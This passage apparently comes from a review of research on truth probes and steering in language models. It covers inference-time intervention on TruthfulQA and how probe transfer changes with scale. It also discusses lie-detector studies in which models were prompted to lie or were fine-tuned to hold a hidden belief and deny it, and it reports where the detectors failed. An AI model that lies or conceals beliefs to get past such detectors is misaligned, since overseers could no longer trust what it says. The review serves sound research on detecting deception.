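One question asks whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The prompt labels two premises as correct: that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and that December is in winter there. It then labels one of the answers as either correct or incorrect. The premises support "December" and contradict "June".

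The researchers shifted the premises' activations along a truth direction towards "false" at layers 8 to 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, at the word "correct" and the full stop after it. They then measured the conclusion's position along the same direction. They compared directions obtained with logistic regression, mass-mean probing and a variant of CCS that looks for a direction in which a statement and its negation are mirror images.

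The shift lowered the probe's probability for conclusions that the premises supported and raised it for conclusions that they contradicted, by at most about ten percentage points. By comparison, including the premises in the text raised the mass-mean probe's average probability for supported conclusions by 22 to 36 points in the 7B model, depending on the probe's training data. The shift therefore had only a partial effect, as one would expect if the model also gets information about the premises from elsewhere.

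The opposite movements matter because these probes also react to irrelevant text. With probes trained without premises on the 7B model, random letters or unrelated sentences often moved the conclusion's score about as much as the real premises did. If shifting the premises had merely disturbed the model, or if attention heads had copied the shift forward to the conclusion, both kinds of conclusion should have moved the same way. Their opposite movements suggest that the model combined the premise's altered truth value with the relation between premise and conclusion.

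Schouten and colleagues also gave all the shifts the same length, which removes the scaling problem in the Geometry of Truth experiment. The logistic regression direction still had a smaller effect than the directions from the other two methods, so it is worse for steering.

The experiment measures only the probe's reading of the conclusion, so it doesn't show that the model would have changed its answer. It is evidence that later processing uses the direction, while the Geometry of Truth experiment provides evidence that shifting activations along the direction can change the label the model outputs.

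### Preferring correct answers

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues tested whether steering makes a model assign more probability to a correct answer relative to an incorrect one. This effect is related to but simpler than that of *inference-time intervention*, covered in the next section, which steers models towards more truthful free-form answers.

They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,024 factual questions from a checked version of the SimpleQA benchmark. Each question had its correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, so if the correct answer was a person's name, the wrong one was too. The researchers measured

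log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

before and after adding a direction to the output of the feed-forward network at layer 15. They compared 14 domain-specific directions with one general direction, all from the procedure that repeatedly deletes directions from the activations.

Steering with the domain-specific directions raised the difference between the log-probabilities of the correct and wrong answers by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 1.05. Steering with the general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which multiplies the ratio by about 0.93. The effects were largest, at about +0.10 and −0.11, on the tenth of questions where the model already favoured the correct answer most strongly, and minimal where it favoured the wrong answer. Where steering helped, it made the wrong answer less probable and left the correct answer's probability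 unchanged.

Ying and colleagues acknowledge that these effects are modest and change the model's confidence without reliably flipping its answers. They suggest that only the domain-specific parts of a general direction may influence the output. If so, the general direction would be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

The result is compatible with the high NIEs because the two experiments test different predictions. Marks and Tegmark changed the activations of one finished statement and then asked for its label. Ying and colleagues added the same vector at every token, whichever answer followed. If the direction means "this statement is true", adding it everywhere could make the correct and the wrong answer look equally true, with no clear reason for the gap between them to grow. A model could therefore rely on the direction when it judges statements and still show a small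 effect in the second experiment.

The general direction in this experiment also came from training data that included sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues think this direction mixes factual truth with variation related to sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the model's preference for correct answers even more than the general direction did. The negative result therefore applies to this mixture, and a direction fitted only to several kinds of factual truth might behave differently.

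### Answers given in character

Steering shows that a model can respond to a truth direction, but its answers may normally depend on something else. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested this by removing truth directions while Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models played a European scholar living in 1500. The models judged falsehoods that people believed at the time.

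The models called 3% to 6% of these falsehoods true without the persona and 41% to 89% true with it. The truth probes' outputs also moved towards "true" with the persona. Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%, which suggests that changes along those directions explain little of the change in the answers.

Ghosh also trained a truth probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. Results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when Ghosh used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect of the persona but less certain about the mechanism, and notes that the results cover only linear probes.

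These findings limit what we can infer from probe readings about the cause of an answer, but they don't show that models never use a truth direction. For example, a hypothetical model might answer "true" when t + s is positive, where t is a falsehood's position along the truth direction and s is a separate feature that represents what the character would say.

| Condition | t | s | t + s | Answer |
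|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | −1 | 0 | −1 | False |
| Persona | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | True |
| No persona, truth direction removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undecided |
| Persona, truth direction removed | 0 | 2 | 2 | True |
| No persona, 2 added along the truth direction | 1 | 0 | 1 | True |

The persona raises the score by 2.5 normally and by 2 with the truth direction removed, so removal reduces the effect by only 20%. Without a persona, however, the model's answer depends entirely on the truth direction, and steering along it flips the answer. The same model could therefore show both high NIEs on ordinary statements and Ghosh's small reductions. Removing the direction without any persona and checking whether the model can still label plain facts would test ordinary use more directly.

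Incomplete removal is another possible explanation. Deleting one probe's direction often leaves others from which a new probe can read truth. Ying and colleagues extracted five general directions in succession this way. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and colleagues that explains when a single deletion is enough. If true and false statements have the same average activations, no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, as measured by the usual training losses. The averages become equal only if the deleted direction is the mass-mean direction, μ⁺ − μ⁻. Deleting a logistic regression direction usually leaves some difference between the averages, which the model could still use. Even deleting the mass-mean direction guarantees the result only for data with the same difference in averages, and it leaves any non-linear information in place.

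Models in character may answer by a route that mostly bypasses the truth directions. That alone would not be a problem for lie detection, because a detector is most useful when a model's output differs from what it represents as true. It is more concerning that, in Ghosh's experiment, the probes' outputs shifted towards "true" on the falsehoods that the models had started to endorse, which makes those falsehoods harder for a probe to detect.

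## Inference-time intervention on truthfulness heads

Marks and Tegmark's steering changed how a model labelled a finished statement. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tested whether a similar shift makes a model's own answers more truthful. Their method, ITI, adds a fixed vector to the outputs of a few attention heads while the model generates text. It doubled one model's score on the TruthfulQA benchmark. How strongly this supports a truth direction depends on which answers score well on the benchmark.

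### What TruthfulQA rewards

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to elicit "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that a model gives because they are common in human writing. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. They got 437 of the questions by testing candidates on GPT-3 and removing those it consistently answered correctly. They wrote the other 380 without testing them.

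An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "I have no comment" would score 100% on truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored whether each answer was informative. The best version of GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A human participant scored 94% and 87% on these measures.

Li and colleagues' main score is the average truthfulness of the answers multiplied by their average informativeness. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models, known as GPT-judge, graded the answers.

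### From probes to a shift

Like LLaMA2-7b-chat, LLaMA-7B has 1,024 attention heads with 128 outputs each. ITI works in five steps:

1. Join each question to each of its reference answers, which gives 5,918 pairs with true or false labels. Record every head's output at the last token.
2. For each head, train a linear probe on four fifths of the pairs and measure its accuracy on the rest.
3. Rank the heads by this accuracy and keep the top K.
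4. For each of these heads, compute the mass-mean direction θ, scaled to length 1. Measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ.
5. While the model writes an answer, add α·σ·θ to the head's output at every token, where α sets the strength.

Leaving out the feed-forward network, the residual stream then changes at each layer by

x after the layer = x before the layer + Σ Q(o + α·σ·θ)

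where the sum runs over the layer's heads, o is a head's normal output, and Q is the matrix that converts its 128 numbers into the residual stream's 4,096. For heads outside the top K, θ is zero.

Probe accuracy was 83.3% for the best head, the 18th in layer 14, and at chance for many others. A probe on the combined outputs of all the heads reached 84.4%, so the best head alone held nearly all the information that a linear probe could use.

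Li and colleagues chose K = 48 and α = 15 after trying different settings on 81 questions. A shift of 15 standard deviations moves a head's output far outside its usual range. If the head's outputs are roughly normally distributed and a probe can label 83% of them correctly, the averages for true and false answers are only about 1.4 standard deviations apart, less than a tenth of the shift. The model can tolerate such large shifts because each head contributes little to the residual stream. Shifts of 20 standard deviations in random directions barely changed its behaviour.

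Li and colleagues got worse results when they shifted every head. With the best α for each method, LLaMA-7B's combined score was 35.4% with all heads shifted and 42.3% with only the selected ones shifted. Most heads carry little information about truth, so shifting them mainly disturbs the model. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Llama2-7B-Chat, whose multiple-choice accuracy was 28.5% without steering, peaked at 33.9% with 30 heads steered, and fell to 17.8% with all 1,024.

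The shift is the same for every question and token, and Q is linear, so Q(o + α·σ·θ) equals Q·o plus the constant α·σ·Q·θ. Adding up these constants over a layer's heads gives a single vector, which can be stored in the layer's bias term (a fixed vector that a layer adds to its output). The edited model then needs almost no extra computation. But the bias is the same whether the model is writing a true sentence or a false one, so it acts more like a general tendency than a correction of particular errors.

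### Results on TruthfulQA

Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table gives percentages. In the multiple-choice test, an answer is correct if the model gives the true option a higher probability than any false one.

| Model | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 32.7 | 27.8 |
| Alpaca with ITI | 65.1 | 66.6 | 31.9 |
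| Vicuna | 51.5 | 55.6 | 33.3 |
| Vicuna with ITI | 74.0 | 88.6 | 38.9 |

Dividing the first column by the second gives the average informativeness. For Alpaca, the intervention lowered it only from 99% to 98%, so the gain in truthfulness did not come from refusing to answer. For Vicuna, it fell from 93% to 84%, so part of the gain came from uninformative answers. Vicuna also became worse at predicting ordinary web text, with its perplexity roughly doubling.

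ITI raised multiple-choice scores, which measure how the models rank given answers, by only four to six percentage points, far less than it improved their written answers.

Li and colleagues also compared ITI with other methods on LLaMA-7B, using only 5% of the questions for training. The combined score was 30.5% without intervention, 36.1% after fine-tuning, and 43.5% with ITI. A prompt containing example questions and answers did better than ITI, at 49.5%, and adding ITI to it raised the score only to 51.4%.

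The results depended heavily on the choice of direction. The next table compares the directions on LLaMA-7B, with half of the questions used for training and the best α for each.

| Direction | α | Truthful × informative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 |
| Mass-mean | 20 | 42.3 |

The random-direction result shows that disturbing the heads arbitrarily doesn't produce the gain. The probe's weight direction separates true from false answers best, but shifting the heads along it raised the score by only about four points, compared with twelve for the mass-mean direction. Li and colleagues conclude that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful answers. However, mass-mean directions also pick up features other than truth, which could explain part of their advantage.

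### Caution, style or truth

True and false answers in TruthfulQA differ in wording. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of each answer, such as its length and its number of negations and hedges. The classifier was 68.9% accurate without seeing the questions. Negation mattered most. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. This makes sense, because the right reply to a question based on a myth is often "No".

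The baseline for the best head's 83.3% should therefore be closer to 69% than 50%. The comparison is only approximate, because Namjoo and colleagues used a newer version of the benchmark with one true and one false answer per question. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) had shown that simple rules that compare the options, for example to find the odd one out, could in theory get 79.6% of the original multiple-choice questions right without using the question text. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) then introduced the newer version. Such rules can't explain ITI's multiple-choice gains, because the model scores each option separately.

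Classifiers trained on TruthfulQA pick up the surface cues. Namjoo and colleagues built a test set of 131 questions in which the false answer, rather than the true one, has the negation, hedging or extra length. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B was only 27% accurate on this set after training on TruthfulQA, and 45% accurate after training on a version without the most revealing pairs. ITI's vectors come from the same kind of answers, so they probably contain some of these cues too. Steering with vectors recomputed from that reduced version would show how much of ITI's gain depends on wording.

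Caution is another possible explanation. As Li and colleagues increased α, the model answered "I have no comment" more often. They used the standard TruthfulQA prompt, which instructs the model to avoid common myths and to give this reply unless it is completely certain. A stronger shift might therefore make the model follow these instructions more closely.

The published answers suggest that ITI works better when the model only has to deny a myth. It corrected 8 of 13 false answers about superstitions but only 5 of 15 about weather, where the model usually needs to know a specific fact. Asked about walking under a ladder, the model changed its answer from "You will have bad luck" to "Nothing happens if you walk under a ladder". But when asked where it never stops raining, it replaced one false answer, the rain forest, with another, the desert. Some of the corrections are doubtful. One answer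 counted as corrected says that stepping on cracks in the pavement may break your leg, instead of your mother's back.

A reader of the forum post announcing *Inference-Time Intervention* suggested that the shift makes the model take on the persona of a careful, fact-focused speaker. The shift is constant, which fits this suggestion. A persona can produce gains of this size. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's share of truthful and informative answers from 61.1% to 80.2% with a prompt that cast the model as a fact-checker and asked it to reason step by step.

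If the persona explanation is right, θ may represent how the model should speak, while the facts are stored elsewhere. The model could still have a representation of truth, because speaking carefully lets it replace a myth with a correct and informative answer only if it has the correct information.

Li and colleagues also trained a second probe on the best head, at right angles to the first. Because it still did better than chance, they conclude that truth lies in a subspace with more than one dimension. Their own illustration shows that this doesn't follow. The centres of its two elongated clouds of points differ along a single line, and the best boundary classifies 82.5% of the points correctly, but a boundary at right angles to it still classifies 70.5%. The second probe could also be detecting negation or another surface cue.

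### Whether the selected heads are special

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) used interventions on 16 heads in Alpaca to test whether successful steering shows that the selected heads are where the model represents truth. With ITI's own vectors, steering the heads with the most accurate probes worked much better than steering random sets of 16, which often had no noticeable effect.

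New vectors were then trained directly on the model's outputs to make true answers more likely relative to false ones. With these vectors, random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the results of fine-tuning across all heads. Of 24 randomly chosen heads, five each produced the full effect on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

These results are evidence against the claim that truthfulness is located in particular heads, but they are weaker evidence on whether a truth direction exists. Training can find a vector that produces the desired answers at almost any head, because every head writes to the same residual stream. ITI's vectors, by contrast, come only from differences between true and false answers, and they worked only in heads where those differences were clear. Wang and Veitch suggest a less interesting explanation for this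 pattern, that the estimated direction is mostly noise in heads with inaccurate probes.

Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, found that further training largely preserves the ranking of heads. They scored each head by how well a probe could tell truthful from hallucinated answers, given a supporting text or image. Scores from base models and from versions trained to process images correlated at 0.77 to 0.98 when the probing data were similar. Between the unrelated models Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, the correlation was 0.04 to 0.08.

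The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the 18th head in one model has no particular counterpart in a model trained separately. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that the two models represent truth differently. These scores also measure agreement with the text or image in the prompt rather than knowledge of the world.

### Other datasets

Li and colleagues applied the directions and settings from TruthfulQA to three other datasets without any retuning. The table gives LLaMA-7B's percentage accuracy.

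| Dataset | Without ITI | With ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6 | 51.3 |
| TriviaQA | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| MMLU | 35.7 | 40.2 |

On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the model chose between the right answer and a plausible false one written by GPT-4, so guessing would score 50%. ITI moved the model from slightly below chance to slightly above it on Natural Questions. The gain on MMLU is more informative because its wrong options come from the benchmark. That gain was also larger than the one on TriviaQA, and Li and colleagues think this is because MMLU's questions and answers resemble TruthfulQA's.

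A model can't improve on these tests by declining to answer, so caution alone doesn't explain the gains. The gains are somewhat surprising because probes trained on TruthfulQA were close to chance on other datasets.

Zhan and colleagues, again using heads selected on TruthfulQA, found larger gains with Llama2-7B-Chat on two datasets where the answer had to match the reference exactly. ITI raised accuracy from 38.0% to 47.0% on CLUTRR, which asks how characters in a short story are related, and from 21.0% to 30.4% on MQuAKE, whose questions require combining several facts.

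These results show that ITI can help outside TruthfulQA, but not necessarily by making the model more truthful. CLUTRR's answers follow from the story, so avoiding misconceptions should make no difference. Exact matching also rewards short, direct answers, so ITI could raise scores by changing the model's style.

### Newer models

Zhan and colleagues also reran ITI on seven models. They compared it with REAL, which uses the same mass-mean vectors but selects heads with a non-linear classifier and shifts higher-scoring heads more. The table gives percentage accuracy on TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice questions.

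| Model | No steering | ITI | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 25.5 | 27.4 | 34.3 |
| Llama2-7B | 26.9 | 32.9 | 39.3 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 28.5 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 35.4 | 35.0 | 38.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6 | 36.7 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 30.7 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.2 | 24.5 | 44.4 |

ITI helped the three oldest 7B models but lowered the scores of the newer Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. Zhan and colleagues suspect the cause is grouped-query attention, a design in which several heads share part of their computation. But REAL successfully steers heads in the same models, so at most the design makes linear probes a poor guide to which heads to steer. The choice of heads also explains most of REAL's advantage on Llama2-7B-Chat, where REAL was almost as accurate (36.9%) when every selected head got the same shift.

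ITI also lowered the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's written answers that GPT-5 mini judged truthful, from 76% to 57%, while REAL raised it to 81%. When asked what happened to Paul McCartney on November 9, 1966, the model without steering said it had no comment. With ITI, it invented a car accident in which he broke his legs. ITI made some of this model's answers less cautious, the opposite of its effect on LLaMA-7B.

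Sun's reimplementation of ITI also did not improve Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers. At the best of four steering strengths (α), 56% of answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 58% without steering. This is a weak test because it covered only 100 questions and the largest α was 5, a third of the value Li and colleagues used.

Sun also found that scores depend on the judge. The same unsteered answers scored 61% with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, 51% with Qwen-235B and 39% with GPT-6 Astra. Asking the model to revise its own answers raised the score by 3.1 points with the Llama judge but lowered it by 3.9 with GPT-6 Astra. Gains of a few points in written answers are therefore hard to interpret, although a swing of this size could not explain Alpaca's 33-point gain.

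Several successors to ITI replace the fixed shift with one that adapts to the question. *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) describes *LITO* as generating answers at increasing intervention strengths and selecting the most accurate. The method in *Steering When Necessary* (2025) intervenes only on some answers and adjusts the strength. It still had the original trade-off on Llama2-7B-Chat, where steering more heads or steering them more strongly made the answers more truthful but less informative.

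*From Weights to Activations* (2026), a survey of steering methods, lists truthfulness among the behaviours that such interventions can "reliably modify" without retraining, citing studies from 2023 and 2024. The newer Llama and Qwen results contradict that assessment for the original ITI. REAL's gains show that mass-mean vectors can still work in these models, but those vectors come from TruthfulQA's answers, so caution or style could explain these gains too.

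## How the separation changes with model size

Truth probes have tended to transfer better in larger and newer models, though there are exceptions, and size is only one possible cause of the trend. ITI's original vectors often failed in newer models, but that doesn't mean truth is harder to read from those models' activations.

### Three sizes of LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark plotted "larger than" and "smaller than" statements on their first two principal components in three models of the same family.

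| Model | How the statements group |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | By surface features, such as whether they contain the token "eighty" |
| LLaMA-2-13B | By truth, but in opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison |
| LLaMA-2-70B | By truth, along a common direction |

They suggest that larger models linearly represent more abstract features. A small model mainly represents surface features of the text. A medium-sized one may represent something like the close association between a city and its country, and a large one may represent what true statements on different topics have in common. The same progression may occur across the layers of a single model.

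The plots show only the features that account for most of the variation in the activations, so a model can have a feature that doesn't appear in them. In the earlier example with two features, the cosine between the axes for two datasets is (p² − q²)/(p² + q²), where p is the strength of the truth feature and q is the strength of a feature whose relation to truth reverses between the datasets. If q stays at 2 and p grows from 1 to 3, the cosine rises from −0.60 to 0.38. The axes go from largely opposed to partly aligned, although the model has gained no new feature. LLaMA-2-13B probably already had a truth direction, because probes trained on both kinds of comparison were 97% accurate on Spanish translations.

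Marks and Tegmark also charted each probe's average accuracy over the test datasets. They conclude that probes generalize better in larger models, with generally high transfer at both 13B and 70B. The four mass-mean results that Garg lists average 69% for the 13B model and 72% for the 70B model. The average changed little even though transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" improved a lot and transfer from plain to negated statements about cities got much worse.

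Steering was also more effective in the 70B model than in the 13B model for eight of the ten truth directions, as measured by the average of each direction's two NIEs. These eight included all the directions from logistic regression and CCS. The exceptions were the two mass-mean directions trained on cities. One of them was the strongest direction in the 13B model, and its average fell slightly, from 0.91 to 0.88. Most of the eight improved more at making true statements look false than at the reverse, so a general push towards FALSE could account for part of the gains.

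### Which models pass a negation test

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether all language models have a consistent truth direction. They used statements on six topics (animals, cities, chemical elements, inventors, Spanish words and general facts), mostly following *Truth is Universal*. For each topic, they trained probes on the affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. A model passed a topic if the AUROC was above 0.5.

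| Model | Topics passed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-trained | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-trained | 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models represent truth consistently. They argue that probes fail on negation because the language models are inconsistent, and dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's view that these failures show a weakness of the probes.

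Bao and colleagues also tested whether more complex probes help by comparing logistic regression, mass-mean probes, a non-linear network like Azaria and Mitchell's, and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest gap between true and false statements. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the four performed almost equally well on negation. They left out TTPD, the classifier from *Truth is Universal*, partly because they expect a separate polarity-sensitive direction to matter less in capable models.

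The pass mark is low, since an AUROC of 0.51 is enough. It also measures something narrower than whether a model has a truth direction. In the notation of the section on negation, a mass-mean probe passes only if t_A and t_N point partly the same way, and

t_A · t_N = 2(t_G + t_P) · 2(t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

A model passes the test only if the general direction, t_G, is longer than the polarity-sensitive one, t_P, however well t_G separates true from false. Llama-2-7B failed on cities, yet Schouten and Bloem found a direction in that model that separated true from false city statements with and without "not". The number of topics a model passes is better read as a measure of how strongly the model represents truth compared with features such as association.

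The choice of layer affects this comparison too. For each model, Bao and colleagues used only the layer where true and false statements differed most relative to the variation within each group, which was layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. Poulis and colleagues found that this ratio peaked at different layers for different tasks of their own. They also found t_G and t_P about equally strong at layer 12 in the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, so the 8B model might have passed more topics if tested a few layers later.

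### From plain statements to answers

In a second group of tests, Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative and negated statements from all six topics together. In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". They did better on "and" than on "or" for three topics (animals, elements and Spanish words). Across the Llama models, probe accuracy on both kinds of compound statement tended to rise with model capability.

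The same probes also transferred to question answering, although none of their training data resembled it. One test used 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in the MMLU exam benchmark, with one right and one wrong answer per question. The other used Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions. Probes usually did better when the prompt contained worked examples, and on MMLU, making three of the five examples wrong had almost no effect. The probes were evidently responding to the final answer rather than to how truthful the prompt was overall. Poulis and colleagues describe the transfer to these benchmarks as weaker than the transfer to logical changes.

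On MMLU, probes trained on plain statements generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. Azizian and colleagues found the opposite on their datasets, where a probe trained on the target task always did better. One possible reason is that Llama-3.1-8B can't answer many MMLU questions correctly, so the correct labels often disagree with what the model represents as true. Such labels would be poor training data, and plain statements about well-known facts have few of them.

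Bao and colleagues also used an SVM probe to filter the TriviaQA answers, 55.3% of which were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct.

| Model's answer | Share of all answers | Accepted by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55.3% | 93% |
| Wrong | 44.7% | 65% |

The probe rarely rejected a correct answer, but it accepted almost two thirds of the wrong ones. A stricter cut-off would catch more errors but also reject more correct answers.

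The probes also worked when the truth depended on a text in the prompt, as in questions about a passage or summaries of a news article. The summaries are weaker evidence because the true ones came from the original dataset and the false ones from a separate collection of annotated hallucinations, so a probe could partly rely on differences in style. The summaries that Liu and colleagues used have the same weakness.

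### Lie detectors in 31 models

The largest study of how lie detection changes with capability is *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

A lie here means a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. Detecting lies is a different task from separating true and false statements. A model that reads "The city of Paris is in Japan" in a dataset is processing a false statement, but it isn't lying. A lie detector has to identify when the model asserts something it believes to be false, and it may do so by detecting an intention or instruction to deceive, without representing whether the statement is true.

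For the main test, Cooney and colleagues gave models TriviaQA questions with one of 64 system prompts that encourage honesty or one of 64 that encourage lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it had learned the answer. The four detectors use different information.

| Detector | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Reasoning judge | Another model reads the reasoning and the answer, but not the system prompt |
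| Instruction-pair probe | Activations while the model writes its answer |
| Follow-up probe | The activation at the model's "yes" or "no" when asked whether it has just lied |
| Unrelated questions | The probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated questions asked afterwards |

The instruction-pair probe, designed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, learns from identical sentences under honest and dishonest instructions. The researchers retrained the last three detectors for each model and set each cut-off so that the detector flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. Random guessing would score 0.5.

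All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general capability index was between 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agree perfectly. But models of very different sizes can be equally capable by this index. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-4B both score 14, although the Llama model is more than 17 times as large. The results for individual models show that the probes' accuracy follows size and capability only loosely.

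| Model | Capability index | Instruction-pair probe | Follow-up probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Within the Qwen3 generation, accuracy rose with model size up to 14 billion parameters and then fell. The two scores were 0.25 and 0.14 higher on Qwen3.5-4B than on Qwen3-4B, which is the same size. Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the study, has about a trillion parameters, yet both probes did worse on it than on Qwen3.5-4B.

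Some of the overall trend may have causes other than clearer internal representations. The reasoning judge scored 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, and 0.85 or more on most of the reasoning models. More capable models may also be more reliable at following instructions to lie. Cooney and colleagues add that some prompts, such as role-play, could make a model adopt the false belief, in which case its answer isn't a lie.

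### Models trained to hide a belief

Lies that a model is prompted to tell may differ from lies it has learned to tell. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 versions of Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B to have a hidden belief or behaviour and deny it. One version believes that the user is female. It uses feminine forms when translating a sentence into French, but when asked about the user's gender, it answers that it has no information.

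This design is meant to address a problem with earlier tests, in which a model trained to deny something may have learned only to produce the denial without believing it. The researchers kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning clearly showed the belief. They also checked whether the belief affected new tasks. Qwen 3.5 versions with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of cases, and Qwen 3.6 versions did so in 78%.

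The table gives median scores for prompted lying and for the trained models.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction-pair probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC was still 0.75. It often ranked lies above honest answers, which means the cut-off caused much of the failure. This probe has had cut-off problems before. Cooney and colleagues found that the original paper's code did not match its description, and after they corrected this, the share of lies caught in a role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73%.

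The reasoning judge still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. But the researchers had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief, which favors a detector that reads the reasoning.

The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues gave the model the secret about gender through a prompt instead of training, the instruction-pair probe still performed at chance, so training can't be the main cause of its failure there. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 with the prompt, which suggests that training weakened it. These lies also concern the model's own knowledge and behaviour, whereas the instruction-pair probe was fitted on sentences about the outside world.

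The researchers measured the trend across 31 models only for prompted lying. The models trained to lie all had 27 billion parameters, so whether the trend extends to trained lying is unknown. The results also don't show that larger models are worse at representing truth, or that lies become harder to detect as models grow.

### Four explanations of the trend

Larger models have learned more facts, which would raise probe accuracy even if they represented truth the same way smaller ones do. Suppose a probe perfectly detects which statements a model represents as true, and the model guesses at chance on facts it hasn't learned. If it has learned 60% of the facts, the probe will be 80% accurate, and if it has learned 90%, the probe will be 95% accurate. This could explain much of the improvement on trivia and exam questions. It is a poor explanation for Llama-2-7B's failure on negated statements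 about cities, because Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was 92% accurate on affirmative statements about cities in the same model.

Marks and Tegmark propose that larger models represent truth more abstractly. This explanation fits the number comparisons and most of the negation results, where transfer improved on facts that the smaller models probably knew too. But the 70B model transferred poorly from plain to negated statements about cities, which is evidence against a steady progression with size.

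A third possibility is that larger models give a probe more dimensions to use. The 70B Llama models have 8,192 dimensions, compared with 4,096 in the 7B and 8B models. With more dimensions, a probe has more weights to adjust, and unrelated features can overlap less. The cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√d, or 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.011 in 8,192.

Several results suggest that the number of dimensions in a model matters little to the separation. Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained probes on statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the normal model, which has the same number of dimensions. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, two directions were enough to beat chance on the training dataset, and about 256 preserved the transfer to PopQA.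 Even the 2-billion-parameter model in that experiment has 2,304 dimensions. With only four directions, the probe's ranking on PopQA fell below chance, so too few dimensions can hurt, but none of these models is close to having too few.

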